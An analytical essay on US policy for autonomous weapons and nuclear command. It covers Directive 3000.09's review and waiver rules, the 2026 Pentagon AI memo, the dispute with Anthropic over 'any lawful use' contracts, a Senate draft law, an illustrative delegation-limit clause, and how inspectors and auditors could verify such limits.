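The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Arms Control Today reports has lacked a clear definition. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it permits such weapons if they pass its reviews. It does not require a person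 to approve each shot, so the human judgment may consist of deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or request input from an operator.

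An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This is close to the principle that test results apply only to the conditions tested. Testing must be realistic and include enemies who adapt, and engineers must test whether later software changes have weakened critical safety features.

The directive, however, specifies no failure rate. It calls for minimising failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It also makes the head of research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so someone was evidently expected to choose numbers.

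Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

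Patriot and Aegis probably belong to the second group when they defend against missiles. Exempting them is understandable because they have only seconds to act and crews can stop them, but the review would then not cover the kind of weapon that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The testing rules still apply to exempt weapons.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and human judgement.

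Outsiders can hardly tell how often the Pentagon has used the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, and the outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver (Breaking Defense, 2023). At a briefing in January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Over the following months, DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the Pentagon how it was carrying out the updated policy, but it stayed quiet about the reviews.

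### Whether the directive reaches nuclear weapons

The directive's provisions neither name nor exclude nuclear weapons. They apply to the use of lethal force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so a nuclear-armed drone that chose its own targets would appear to need the senior review. A ballistic missile aimed at a target that people selected would count as semi-autonomous at most and would be exempt from that review.

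But the directive applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover software that merges radar data, assesses whether an attack is real or prepares strike options for the president. It therefore covers nuclear weapons mainly at the last stage of the chain, where hardly anyone proposes to use AI, and omits the earlier stages, where armed forces are most likely to adopt it. The government would need a separate rule for warning and planning software.

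### The January 2026 memo and the directive's present status

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department (Department of War, 2026). The memo does not mention or cancel Directive 3000.09, but several of its orders could weaken the directive in practice.

The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is departmental policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive even the directive's testing rules, which the deputy secretary's waiver does not cover. The memo also orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it. It is arguable whether a directive on weapons counts as AI guidance, though this one does contain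 rules about AI. Hegseth's general instruction is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memo's timetable is also hard to reconcile with thorough testing. It calls for the latest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of public release. At the 20 usable trials a day assumed for the invented battery above, that would allow 600 trials. Even with no failures, 600 trials would only support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 200. This limit matters much more for a model that helps to choose targets than for one that drafts letters.

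The directive remained in force after the memo, and in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the senior review and its waiver as current policy. On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the update was due by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

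### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memo also ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic would not accept this for its Claude models. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, it had already prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human involvement. The Pentagon issued an ultimatum in February (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, and the government labelled it a security risk. By late August a federal judge had found that the government was retaliating against the company.

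The Pentagon and Anthropic could both say they favoured human judgement and still disagree about particular weapons. Under the directive, the Pentagon may field a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, once senior officials have approved it. An "any lawful use" contract would let the Pentagon put Claude in that weapon, but Anthropic's terms would not.

A reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments, rather than their suppliers, should decide how armed forces fight, and that one company's contract does not restrict a competitor's model. The argument for Anthropic's position is that "lawful" is a weak standard, and that the human-decision threshold for conventional weapons is departmental policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

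Anthropic's terms would not have settled where the threshold lies either. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes them as keeping a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, but there were people in that chain at Minab. A statute specifying which decisions people must make, and with what evidence, would be better than a contract because it would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers.

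### The Senate committee's draft law

The Senate Armed Services Committee included part of such a statute in its draft of the 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Today reports that the draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement and makes the senior review a legal requirement. The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a principle that Senator Mark Kelly had promoted (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

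The draft explains this in more detail than the directive does. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop it. The system needs a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it must give its controllers enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, although the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

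The repository could be the most useful of these provisions for setting thresholds. NORAD before June 1980 and the planners of American air strikes both lacked such records. Each entry would need to record the software version, the machine's estimate, what happened, who could have intervened and how long they had.

The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June, so software could still choose which targets to present to the president. The draft's ban also does not mention warning or alert measures.

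The words "for any decision" could also be disputed, because a broad reading might prohibit software that only informs the president's decision. The committee probably did not intend this, since it left targeting alone, but a clear definition would prevent the dispute.

The draft is open to autonomous weapons. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon is already building one and aims to begin its first operations in October 2027. Vincent reports that, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate whatever authority he already has.

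Putting the rules into statute would prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving them, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). That month the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

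The House Armed Services Committee released a final version of the bill on 8 December (Smith 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). A final version can drop or rewrite anything in a committee draft, and it still needs votes in both houses and the president's signature. The Senate committee's provisions therefore remain proposals until they are enacted.

### A model clause

The following clause covers nuclear forces and an invented air defence battery. It is an illustration, and no state has adopted it.

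> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. **Threshold.** Only an authorised person may order the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, declare a nuclear attack real, or raise the alert level of nuclear forces. Only an authorised person may decide on an air defence shot that would injure 12 or more people.
>
> 2. **Delegation limit.** No automatic system may perform any of the nuclear acts in paragraph 1 on its own. An air defence battery may fire without approval only if it estimates that the shot will injure no more than one person. If it cannot make an estimate, it must wait for approval.
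>
> 3. **Test duty.** A battery may fire without approval only if tests of its software version, in the same conditions, have shown with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 shots estimated at the limit would injure 12 or more people. If the software or conditions change, a person must approve every shot until the battery passes new tests.
>
> 4. **Changes.** The duty officer may lower the limit at any time. Only the defence minister may raise it, and only with new test results and the written consent of a test office independent of the operating command. Only the legislature may change paragraph 1, and nobody may waive it.

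The clause refers to "automatic systems" so that nobody can avoid it by arguing that a simple program is not AI. With the same lognormal error of 0.8 as in the earlier margin example, a shot estimated to cause one injury has slightly less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 12 or more.

Paragraph 3 is the most burdensome. By the rule of three, it requires 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and a crew that installed an urgent fix during a raid would have to approve every shot. A force could reduce this burden by testing a wartime version in advance.

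The clause leaves out a yearly accident limit like the one Saltini and Pan propose, because a court or auditor could not determine whether a state had met it. A treaty could still include the limit as a goal.

### Why rivals can't inspect a threshold

States can count each other's missile silos from space, but they can't check a delegation limit that way, because it may be a single number in a file. A state could show inspectors a limit of 1 and raise it to 5 after they left. Showing them the whole program would help an enemy find weaknesses and learn which attacks the battery will treat as harmless.

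Cryptography solves only part of this problem. A state could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its program file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later confirm that the file was unchanged without reading it. They would still not know what the program did or whether the battery was running that file.

Inspectors can read the correct limit and still be misled. Suppose engineers retrain the software and its new estimates are half as high as the old ones for the same shots. The limit in the file is still one injury, but the battery now fires on its own when it would previously have estimated two. As in the earlier example of biased estimates, a shot at the limit becomes more than ten times as likely to pass the threshold.

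States could instead exchange their procedures for nuclear alerts, including which officer may order each step, and invite observers to exercises in which a warning arrives and crews wait for a person's order. A rival would learn that the force can wait for such an order and that its officers have practised doing so, but it could not rule out an automatic mode held in reserve.

Incident reports are harder to fake over a long period, because a rival's satellites and radio receivers may have detected the same event. If bomber crews start their engines by mistake, the other side may see it and can check the explanation against its own data. A report within minutes could also calm a crisis. Governments will be reluctant to admit errors that reveal a weakness, so an agreement might begin with events that are visible from outside, such as unplanned alerts.

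Physical separation is the best evidence about launch itself. Inspectors can see whether a launch panel needs two keys in locks too far apart for one person to turn both, and engineers can trace its cables. But they would miss a connection in a room they did not enter, and few states would let a rival into a working launch centre. A demonstration at a retired or training site would be easier to arrange but would prove less.

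These measures can make a promise more believable, but they can't verify that a country is keeping to a numerical limit. International agreements should therefore focus on kinds of action that leave visible traces, such as alerts, and let each country's own auditors check the numerical limits.

### How an internal auditor would test the limit

Auditors inside a government can inspect systems that are hidden from its rivals. They can also make some of their findings public, as the GAO did in 1981 when it published a report on its audit of NORAD's warning computers. They should not work for the command whose weapons they are checking.

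For the battery in the model clause, an auditor would arrive without notice and compare the fingerprint of the running software with that of the approved version. The auditor would also check that the change log records who last altered the limit, when, and on what evidence. With the launchers disconnected, the auditor would then feed in test cases with estimates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 5 and 50 injuries, and one with no estimate. The battery should be ready to fire without human approval in the first two cases and should refer the rest to a person.

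The auditor would repeat this with the radio link cut, the clock reset, several targets at once and the crew switching between modes. Comparing an estimate with a limit is simple, and engineers can check it almost completely, so a single wrong result should be enough to fail the battery.

The estimates need a separate check. The auditor would run old cases through the new software, including some where investigators have counted the injured, and compare its estimates with the earlier ones and with the investigators' counts. This would show that the retrained software's estimates had halved.

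The auditor next checks what the battery has done. Suppose it received 400 interceptors and 60 remain, so its log should record 340 shots. The log contains 290 automatic shots and 44 that officers approved, which leaves six unexplained. They may have been test firings that someone forgot to enter, or shots that the software did not record. The auditor can find this gap only by counting the missiles in the store, because the software's log can't show what it left out.

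The record of every approved shot should name the officer who approved it and give a time of approval earlier than the time of firing. Approvals entered afterwards suggest that the crew is filling in forms for decisions the machine made. The auditor should also examine all 290 automatic shots, because a random sample of 60 could contain no breaches even if there were about a dozen among the other 230.

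Nuclear forces need a different audit because the type of action determines when a human must decide. The auditor would feed a convincing false attack into separate exercise equipment and record every order that followed. Each order, including one to start engines, should come from a named person with the authority to give it. The auditor would then cut the links to senior commanders to check that no system treats their silence as permission. Finally, engineers would trace the real cables to look for any path from the warning computers to the alert or launch circuits.

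A battery that fails its audit can go back to human approval of every shot while engineers find the fault. If nuclear warning software produces even one alert order by itself, the force should disconnect it from everything except a display, and officers should check the software's output against the raw sensor data.
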